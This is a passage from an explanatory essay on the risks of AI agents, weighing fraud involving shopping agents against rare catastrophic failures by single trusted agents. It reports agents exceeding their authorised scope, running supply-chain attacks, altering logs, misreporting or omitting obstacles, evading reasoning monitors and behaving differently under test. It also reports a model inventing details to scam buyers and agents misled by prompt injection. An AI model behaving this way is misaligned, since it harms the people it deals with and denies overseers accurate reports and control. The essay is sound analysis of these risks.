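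The results varied widely between models, all of them from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every trick. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although the fake emergency had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often made GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, send every payment to the dishonest business.

Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. Like all the other models in that part of the study, it tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. The models chose the first offer 60–100% of the time, and in some tests Sonnet 4.5 always did. A seller could exploit this by answering quickly, without lying.

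The diverted customers might still have got a decent meal, so this experiment is about lost trade more than theft. A newer study, *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deals with outright fraud. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, for example by paying or handing over a password. Deception rates for the six models ranged from 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), with an average of about 22%.

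In 45% of the cases in which a site deceived them, the agents had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner and then paid it, although the website stated that the deposit wouldn't count towards the rental. Agents that raised a concern and carried on usually cited the user's request, as if asking for a booking meant approving any terms the website added. The agents were much more careful with secrets than with money, going ahead in 28% of the scams that requested a payment but only 2% of those that requested passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

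On three of the models, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the request, warning that some websites may be scams. This eliminated most of the deception, lowering the rate by 24 percentage points, while completion of tasks on legitimate sites fell by 3 points.

These rates don't show how often an agent would lose money in normal use. Each test began with the agent already on the site, and the researchers made sure that a sign of fraud was visible before the final step. Losses could be more common in normal use because real scam sites may show no such sign, or less common because agents may rarely visit one. If one agent in 20 landed on a scam site each year and about a fifth of those agents paid, an agent's yearly chance of a loss would be about 1%.

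### Can an agent run the scam?

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether ten models would cheat buyers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, told each model to offer free garden furniture and get the buyer to pay for delivery in advance, either the full $70 or $35 with the rest later. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Grok refused every time. Kimi was the most successful, and it invented names and phone numbers to reassure suspicious buyers. In 133 conversations, the model recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway.

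The same model also played the buyer, so the 61% is a poor guide to how many people would pay. The cost is more informative, at no more than $18 for both sides of all 1,200 conversations, or 1.5 cents each. If only one person in 1,000 paid $35, the swindler would spend about $15 on model time. The swindler would also need accounts, listings and a way to collect the money, none of which Squire tested. But the labour of talking to victims has traditionally limited this kind of fraud, and agents could remove most of that cost.

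Some fraud may soon happen without a person in the conversation. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that overcharging and duplicate billing have long occurred in card payments, but automated sellers can now try them at machine speed. A demand for money in advance may also stop being a warning sign, because buyers always pay before delivery under x402, a payment system for agents.

### How the two risks compare

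| | Fraud through personal agents | One agent's failure in a shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | Often hundreds or thousands of dollars per victim | A billion dollars or more, or mass casualties |
| Victims | Usually one person or household at a time | Everyone who depends on the system |
| Adversary | Always | Not necessary |
| Detection | By the victim or the bank, if at all | Often obvious, but perhaps too late |
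| Reimbursement | Depends on how the victim paid | May exceed what the responsible company owns |
| Early cases | Thousands, most of them affordable | Possibly none before the first disaster |

Fraud is harder to eliminate than an ordinary misconfiguration, because swindlers look for a new trick when a bank blocks one, while a misconfiguration stays fixed once someone corrects it. This difference is smaller for very capable agents, since OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet after the company blocked the first. But fraud is less destructive in one respect, because most swindlers want money and have no reason to destroy a payment system they use themselves, whereas an accident can keep destroying things that are valuable only to their owner.

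People also learn to be careful from small losses. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* points out that someone whose agent books the wrong flight will trust it less next time. The article focuses mainly on a cascade among millions of agents, which may give people no chance to learn gradually, and the same is true of one agent with access to a whole power grid. Near misses can partly make up for this. The PocketOS deletion, which did a tiny fraction of the damage of a catastrophe, led Railway to change its system, but only because the failure became public.

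### Why insurance works better for many small losses

Suppose a million people each have a shopping agent with a 1% chance of losing $500 in a year. The expected loss for the whole group is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × $500 = $5 million

The standard deviation measures how far a year's total typically falls from this average. If the losses are independent, it is

$500 × √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $50,000

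so the total will almost always be between $4.8 million and $5.2 million.

Now suppose that a single agent runs a shared system and has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss in a year. The expected loss is $5 million again, but the standard deviation is

$1 billion × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ $70 million

On average, 199 years out of 200 pass without any loss, and the remaining year costs 200 times the expected amount.

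An insurer could cover the million shoppers for $5.50 each, before running costs. It would collect $5.5 million, pay out about $5 million every year and almost never run short. If it charged the same $5.5 million to cover the single agent, it would need about 180 years of premiums to pay for one disaster. It would therefore have to hold a very large reserve or buy cover from other insurers, and the customer would have to pay for that. Even if the insurer covered 200 such agents with independent risks, it would expect one disaster a year but have about a 26% chance of two or more in any given year.

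The insurer would also struggle to set the price. With a million shopping agents, one year is enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, because the first produces about 10,000 claims and the second about 20,000. For the single agent, ten years without a disaster would not reliably distinguish a yearly risk of 0.5% from one of 5%, because such a record would be 95% likely at the lower risk and 60% likely at the higher one.

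Refunds also work better when each loss is small. A bank can return $500 to thousands of customers and treat it as a cost of doing business. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but people who approve a bank transfer themselves generally have less protection. This gap is serious because bank payments accounted for the largest total losses in 2025, followed by cryptocurrency, according to the FTC. In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks to refund most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. Such a rule also gives banks a reason to look for patterns across the many cases they see.

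Many victims still get nothing back. The FTC obtained over $1.8 billion for consumers in its 2025 fiscal year, about 11% of the fraud losses people reported for calendar 2025, and some of that money was unrelated to those losses.

When an agent makes the purchase, it is less clear who should pay for any loss. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper from the GPT-4 era, gives the example of an agent that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company that deployed the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. The paper argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

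For a plane ticket, holding someone accountable would probably be enough, because whoever is responsible can usually afford to pay. It wouldn't be enough for a billion-dollar loss. If the responsible company has $50 million in assets and no insurance, its victims can recover at most 5% of what they lost. Payment also can't bring back someone who died because a hospital's systems were down.

### When a million agents fail together

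A million agents built on the same model are unlikely to be independent. Correlation expresses this on a scale from 0, where one agent's loss makes another's no more likely, to 1, where either all the agents lose or none do. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the standard deviation rises to

$50,000 × √(1 + 999,999 × 0.1) ≈ $16 million

which is more than 300 times the earlier figure, although the expected loss is still $5 million.

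| | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million agents, independent | $5 million | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Million agents, correlation 0.1 | $5 million | $16 million | $500 million |
| Million agents, correlation 1 | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| One agent in a shared system | $5 million | $70 million | $1 billion |

A correlation of 0.1 can go unnoticed during a long run of good years. In one example, about 0.7% of the agents lose money each year for 99 years out of 100, at a cost of $3.4 million a year. In the other year, a new trick works on about 32% of them and costs $160 million. An insurer that collected $5.5 million a year would look overcautious for decades before the $160 million loss bankrupted it.

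A swindler could cause such a year deliberately. Someone who finds a page that deceives one copy of a popular model can show it to all the other copies, while a human con artist has to start again with each victim. The trick would exploit a single fault, which the model's developer might be able to correct for everyone.

There is little evidence on how strong the correlation would be. Bansal and colleagues found a preference for first offers in every model they tested, which suggests that models from different developers share some weaknesses. But Wu and colleagues found 105 tasks on which different models named the same main concern and made opposite decisions, so a trick that works on one company's agents may fail on another's. Neither study measured the correlation between copies of one model, which would probably be higher.

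A correlated failure can also overwhelm the people who deal with ordinary failures. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company with a few employees to handle the 1% of cases in which its loan-approval chatbot fails. If every copy of the chatbot fails at once, lending stops. A bank with enough staff for 10,000 refund claims a year would have the same problem if 320,000 arrived in one week.

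Even if all the million agents lost $500 each, the total would be $500 million. With two million agents, or losses of $1,000 each, the worst case would reach the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. That loss would still probably do less harm than losing a power grid for a week, since each victim would lose a modest sum and some banks could reverse the payments.

### The Arup payment

A fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, falls between the two risks. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five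 bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

The Arup fraud was an ordinary imposter scam with better technology. But the loss was more than 35,000 times the median for imposter scams, because the scammers had reached someone with access to a company's money. It was about 2.5% of the billion-dollar threshold, and Arup reported that its finances and operations were unaffected. An insurer that covers thousands of companies could absorb a loss of that size.

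No AI agent made the payments at Arup, but if a company gave an agent the same access, swindlers might need only a convincing invoice instead of a video call. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents went ahead in 22% of the cases where a website directed payment to a private individual. Companies already lose large sums this way without agents. IC3, the FBI's centre for online crime complaints, recorded $3 billion in 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. An agent that pays a company's invoices therefore carries a much larger risk than a consumer's shopping agent, even if neither can bring down a shared system.

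### Is fraud the more urgent problem?

There is a good case for dealing with fraud first, because it is certain and already large, while a catastrophe caused by one agent is conjectural. The fraud losses that Americans reported to the FTC for 2025 were about three times the estimated $5.4 billion cost of the CrowdStrike outage, and they recur every year. Nobody has confirmed a case of a deployed agent causing even a billion-dollar loss. If the chance of a $1 billion disaster in a given year were 1%, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, about a ninetieth of the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded.

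Fraud can also be disastrous for the victim. A $30,000 loss may take a household's entire savings, while a large company might barely notice it, yet the two losses count equally in a dollar total.

The comparison understates the catastrophe in some ways. A billion dollars is only the lower limit, and the blackout of 2003 cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The FBI's figure also includes fraud that didn't involve agents or would have happened without AI. Assuming a 2% yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster gives an expected cost of $1 billion a year, slightly more than the FBI's figure. But a sceptic can fairly reply that no data support either assumption, and that a big enough number would make any hypothetical disaster outweigh the fraud.

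The lack of data on catastrophic failures is a better reason to spend most of the money on fraud than to ignore them. If developers wait for evidence before improving shopping agents, the first thousand losses of $500 total $500,000, but if a power grid operator waits, the first loss could cost billions. The work also falls largely to different people, since banks and the makers of shopping agents can reduce fraud while grid operators and hospitals decide how much access to give an agent. That decision costs little if they make it before installing the agent.

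## Would an agent able to cause a catastrophe be trusted while still defective?

It seems that one agent could cause a catastrophe by accident only if it were highly capable, seriously defective and widely trusted at the same time. A sceptic can object that these conditions rarely occur together. An agent should make fewer serious mistakes as it becomes more capable, so the defect should disappear. If a defect remains, testing should reveal it, and nobody would trust the agent with a power grid or the payroll records of 3 million workers.

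This argument works only if capability removes every kind of serious defect, or if testing finds any that remain. Whether either happens depends on the defect. The agent might misunderstand its task, or understand it but pursue a different aim. It might have sound aims but a faulty set-up. Or it might do excellent work nearly every time but fail badly in rare cases.

### The case for the objection

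In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker called stories about superintelligent machines that cause disasters by following instructions "self-refuting". In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips. He said they assume that engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI able to work out how to rewire brains couldn't work out what its owners meant. Pinker argued that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends, so engineers couldn't forget to include these abilities in a brilliant machine.

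Pinker adds that advanced societies test technology before they use it and keep making it safer. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Engineers and governments achieved this strong record partly by studying past accidents, so it is less reassuring if the first accident could be the catastrophe.

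In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system must prove itself in less critical work before anyone lets it make important decisions. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips. Its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it long before anyone gave it a bigger job.

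Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing. Careless companies also fared worse. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep adopting AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They present this as the most likely outcome but don't give a probability.

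Robin Hanson's blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replies to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that people could end up far worse off as AI systems became more capable. Hanson, an economist, draws on principal-agent research, which studies what happens when people pay someone to act for them and can't see everything that person does. He knows of nothing in this research showing that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and the losses in their models are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs someone to manage the kingdom would be better off with less capable helpers.

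All three arguments concern disasters much larger than a billion-dollar accident. Even if Pinker is right about the paper clips, an agent could erase a payroll company's servers and backups, because doing so doesn't require it to be all-powerful. But his reasoning about intelligence and testing also applies to smaller accidents, and it is more convincing for some defects than for others.

### Misunderstanding the task

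The objection is strongest here. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) points out that the classic stories of literal-minded machines predate large language models. These models learn by imitating human text, so they usually interpret a request much as a person would. The article says it is hard to imagine one of them fetching some paper clips and then counting them over and over until it had consumed the world.

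Testing also works well against misunderstandings, because they are usually frequent and easy to see. An agent that took every instruction literally would make obvious mistakes with users' calendars in its first week. Thousands of users would complain to its developer, and no electricity company would consider buying it.

However, even an intelligent agent can lack facts it needs. The payroll company's agent might understand "clear full disks" and still not know that one folder holds the only copy of last year's tax filings. A better agent would be more likely to check before deleting the folder. But if nobody has recorded that this is the only copy, the agent could check and still delete it, as could a brilliant new employee.

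AI Frontiers also warns that newer models may become less human in this respect. After learning to imitate text, they are trained further with rewards for correct answers to hard problems, whatever method produces them. Systems trained only by reward have sometimes found absurd strategies. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor think an agent trained like this would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

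The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were quite useful, and they hadn't misunderstood their task, since many of them recognised that the attack was outside it.

### Pursuing a different aim

If an agent understands what its principal wants but works towards something else, greater capability makes it better at achieving the wrong thing without correcting its aims. Pinker himself writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" to explain why a clever machine need not crave power. He is right, but for the same reason, a clever machine need not have the aims its owners intended, even if it is excellent at interpreting their requests.

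In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers the sceptic's question of why anyone would deploy a defective system that could cause a catastrophe. He agrees that people wouldn't knowingly deploy an obviously unreliable one. If developers can't stop cleaning robots from killing cats, for example, few cleaning robots will be profitable, so few cats will die. Companies also have good reason to fear accidents. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

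He is more worried about systems that behave well during testing and are extremely useful. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and invent clean energy technology in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about helping humans. Scientists keep them in a laboratory at first, but when a pandemic begins or a rival country starts using its own chimpanzees, the pressure to give them more influence becomes hard to resist. Good behaviour in the laboratory wouldn't show what they would do once they could take the food for themselves.

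Carlsmith gives several reasons why decision-makers might get this wrong. A company that profits from an AI system doesn't bear all the harm if the system goes wrong, so it may accept a risk that the public wouldn't. Competition can push it to move faster. The number of decision-makers also matters, because one careless organisation may be enough. Suppose 100 organisations each consider deploying a dangerous system, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one deploys it is

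1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

The 2% figure is invented, and organisations that rely on the same tests would tend to be right or wrong together. The careless organisation would also need access to something important, and the operators of power grids are probably more careful than most. Still, showing that a typical organisation would be sensible isn't enough to make the sceptic's case.

Carlsmith adds that the problem would be worse if the system deceived its testers. A system that can achieve its aims better after deployment has a reason to behave well until then. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They note that developers already test for it, can examine a model's internal workings and can use other AI systems to help. They also expect further safeguards outside the model to limit the damage if it deceives people.

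Carlsmith expects developers to catch crude deception, much as parents catch a young child's lies, but he doubts that this would prepare developers for a system much cleverer than they are. Punishing a model for lying may also teach it to avoid only the lies that its trainers can detect. He estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%. That outcome is far worse than a billion-dollar loss, which an agent could cause without seeking power.

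The evidence so far supports parts of both views. Developers do catch models that misreport their work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But some recent models can often tell when they are being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was remarkably good at this, was harder to monitor than earlier models, and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of how a model will behave in actual use. It doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra was deceiving anyone, because a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it.

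Hanson's research on principals and agents is less comforting than his conclusion suggests. He lists conditions that make an agent harder to manage, including actions the principal can't see and agents that coordinate easily with each other. During the Hugging Face attack, agents altered logs of their own actions and about 700 of them worked together. Greater capability makes it easier for agents to hide their actions and coordinate, so all else may not remain equal as they get smarter. The usual economic models also assume that the principal can influence an agent by withholding pay, but an AI agent doesn't depend on a wage.

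It is reasonable to call deception an engineering problem, but we can't infer from that when it will be solved. Bridges and aircraft were engineering problems too, and people used both for decades before they were reliably safe.

### A sound agent in a faulty set-up

The people who build an agent are usually not the people who install it. A laboratory with hundreds of excellent researchers may develop and test the model, and then an engineer at a payroll company may set it up with a copy of an administrator account to save time. Pinker finds it absurd that the same people could be so gifted and so foolish, but the mistake can be made by someone who had no part in building the agent.

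Making the model more capable doesn't correct the engineer's mistake. A careful agent might help by noticing and reporting that its account has far more access than the job requires. But a more capable agent can do more with the extra access.

The developer's tests can't reveal the fault either, because it doesn't exist until the customer creates it. The payroll company could test the agent together with its account, but the results would be out of date as soon as someone changed a permission. Most small companies would probably rely on the developer's reputation instead.

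Experts make such mistakes too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one of its security tests 122 times and found that in 10 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, AISI had connected the agents to the internet without explicitly telling them how they could use it. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

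Mistakes in a test can also make a defective system look sound. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly predicting what the doctors already knew. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors so many false alarms that they couldn't keep up.

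Epic's tool was far simpler than an AI agent, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without it. But hospitals trusted it with seriously ill patients before anyone discovered how poorly it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex models, and it probably made some hospitals more cautious. The case also shows that a product can pass its tests and still fail after being adopted in a critical setting.

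### Excellent on average, with rare failures

An agent with none of these defects might still make a terrible mistake once in a great many actions. Greater capability should make such mistakes rarer, but it may never eliminate them. This is a problem for the sceptic because people may trust the agent for its excellent record, and they can't easily tell whether that record is good enough.

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

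A 50% success rate is impressive on a two-day task but far too unreliable for running a payroll. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because models fail more often on longer tasks, but the model still fails one in five tasks of that length.

The gap between the two horizons shows how quickly a model's reliability improves as tasks get shorter. METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

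ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how steep the curve is. Suppose h is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that. This ratio is an assumption chosen for the example, not METR's result for Mythos Preview. It makes b about 0.86 and gives these horizons:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
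|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | About 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 19 seconds |
| 99.9999% | About 6 thousandths of a second |

The last row is unreliable, because METR has no tasks that short and a curve fitted to success rates like 50% and 80% can't be trusted at one failure in a million. The table does show that an agent can succeed at two-day tasks half the time and still be far from the reliability that a power grid needs. Most of the failures METR counts are harmless, though, such as a program that doesn't work. The rate of dangerous failures is surely much lower, but the time horizons don't measure it.

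Measuring a very low failure rate directly takes an enormous number of tests. If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, and so

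p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. After a thousand clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million clean trials. Even then, the agent could make 10 serious mistakes in its next 10 million actions. If it fails once during the tests, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to reach the same limit.

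Running three million trials of a long task would be too expensive, though trials lasting a few seconds each would be affordable. In a recent AISI security test, the cheapest successful runs cost a median of $168 each, so 3 million at that price would cost about $500 million. The tester would also have to work quickly because, strictly speaking, results for one model don't carry over to the next, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November.

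The 3/n limit is the worst failure rate that fits the evidence, not an estimate of the actual rate. An agent that passed 1,000 tests might never fail. People also work in dangerous jobs without passing 3 million tests, so requiring that many of an agent could mean rejecting one safer than the person it would replace.

Another advantage of Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual route to trust is that ordinary use doubles as testing. If a million people each let an agent take three actions a day, it completes 3 million actions daily, more than any laboratory could run.

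But people would have to notice the failures and report them, and the actions would have to resemble the ones that matter. A million successful calendar bookings are weak evidence about how an agent would run a power grid during an ice storm. The trials may also be far from independent. An agent that mishandles dates on 29 February could complete 3 million actions a day for almost four years without showing the fault, and then every copy would fail on the same day.

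Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a "capability-reliability gap", which they consider a major barrier to useful agents, and they expect companies to hold back until it closes. This seems right for failures common enough to annoy customers. But a failure that happens once in 5 million actions won't annoy many customers, so it won't hold back sales.

### Does anyone have to trust the agent?

Carlsmith notes that deployment can be gradual, with many separate decisions each giving a system a little more influence. An agent may therefore gain influence without anyone ever considering the whole risk and deciding to trust it, although everything so far assumes that somebody does.

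Suppose a group of hospitals lets an agent read staff email so that it can arrange meetings. A year later, another department lets it send requests to the IT help desk. Each permission looks minor, but if the pharmacy system emails its password-reset links, the agent can now request a reset, open the link and log in, which gives it access to the drug doses without anyone having decided to grant it.

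Small grants of access can also add up across organisations. The server agent's vendor has 3,000 customers. Each trusts the agent only with its own machines, which might be a sensible choice, but together they have let one vendor's instructions reach more machines than any of them would have approved. The companies that installed CrowdStrike's software did much the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something like this, giving the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They think the real problem would be that one company had so much power, and they recommend spreading control more widely. That may well be the right remedy, but they still concede that an ordinary accident could be catastrophic if one agent had enough reach. They also exclude military AI from their analysis.

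*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, argues that people have already given AI access to consequential decisions. Its best example is the American armed forces, which use AI widely. The Pentagon also asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's most advanced model for all lawful purposes. A request doesn't show that access was given, and other examples, such as people letting AI answer their email, involve far lower stakes. But the reply is right that a model that rarely makes errors can still be dangerous, because one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

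The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that AI systems will begin improving themselves rapidly within two to ten years, which could leave too little time for the slow, step-by-step testing that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The scenario of a single accident doesn't depend on this forecast.

An agent can also obtain access by accident, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file. A sufficiently capable agent may not need to find a password. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. The agents had to take control of its research section without login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it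 completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of this test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and some standard Windows protections were off. The models also started with more access than AISI had intended because a router was misconfigured. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

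AISI had also told the agents to break in, so the test doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary job would do so. It does show that refusing to give a very capable agent access may no longer be enough to keep it out. The sceptic's argument relies on people withholding trust, but withholding it matters less if the agent can break in anyway.

### OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that show how a developer treats a capable model with known defects. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and later that month cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

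The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for the sceptics, because testing found the defect and OpenAI withheld the model from customers although its competitors were releasing new ones. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting its work.

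The same case counts against the idea that capability removes defects. OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks with less help from people, but its behaviour got worse. Carlsmith is worried about a defective model that passes its tests. GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so its case can't show how many defects the tests miss.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. AISI tested a pre-release version in simulations of the internet, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, putting harmful code into software that other people use and that was outside the scope of its task. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, so the newer models behaved worse in this test.

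The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, the model occasionally carried out a full attack.

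OpenAI had different results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model exceeds its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without additional safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. In realistic workplace settings, it found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions.

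Both sets of results could be correct, because a developer can remove one kind of bad behaviour and leave a related one in place. OpenAI modelled its test on a known incident, while AISI's simulations gave the model other ways to misbehave. OpenAI's perfect score also doesn't rule out failures on tasks like those it tested. If the test had 300 cases, the failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

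AISI's figures may not apply to the product customers received. OpenAI's normal safeguards should block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness also limits its own results.

OpenAI knew about the outside tests before the release. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, they appeared in the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, but not in the launch announcement. So a developer will sometimes release a model that it knows has a serious defect, at least if it believes its safeguards will contain the defect. That belief may be correct, but the developer is then trusting the safeguards rather than the model, and a customer's faulty set-up can weaken them. The release itself did not give the model control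 of anything critical, since each customer decides what to connect it to.

GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation delayed the next model by only a month or two. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and developers, with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the model for customers' hardest projects.

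According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. Leaving out an obstacle is milder than misreporting an action, and OpenAI evidently judged that the model met its standard. Still, a supervisor who relies on the agent's own reports has slightly less reason to believe them than with GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

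## Do people supervise agents less as the agents improve?

As people gain experience with AI coding agents, they check fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best figures on this, drawn from millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026. The interactions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and from agents that thousands of customers had built on its models. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish but could examine only single actions by the customers' agents.

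At that time Claude Code asked its user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic also measured how often users interrupted a turn, which is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

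The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

Anthropic concludes that people give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But it admits that this figure can't be compared directly with the length of the agent's turns, because the model may work much faster than a person. The longest turns also grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which is better evidence. This pattern suggests that users were learning to trust models they already had, although they may also have taken on bigger tasks, and Anthropic kept improving the product.

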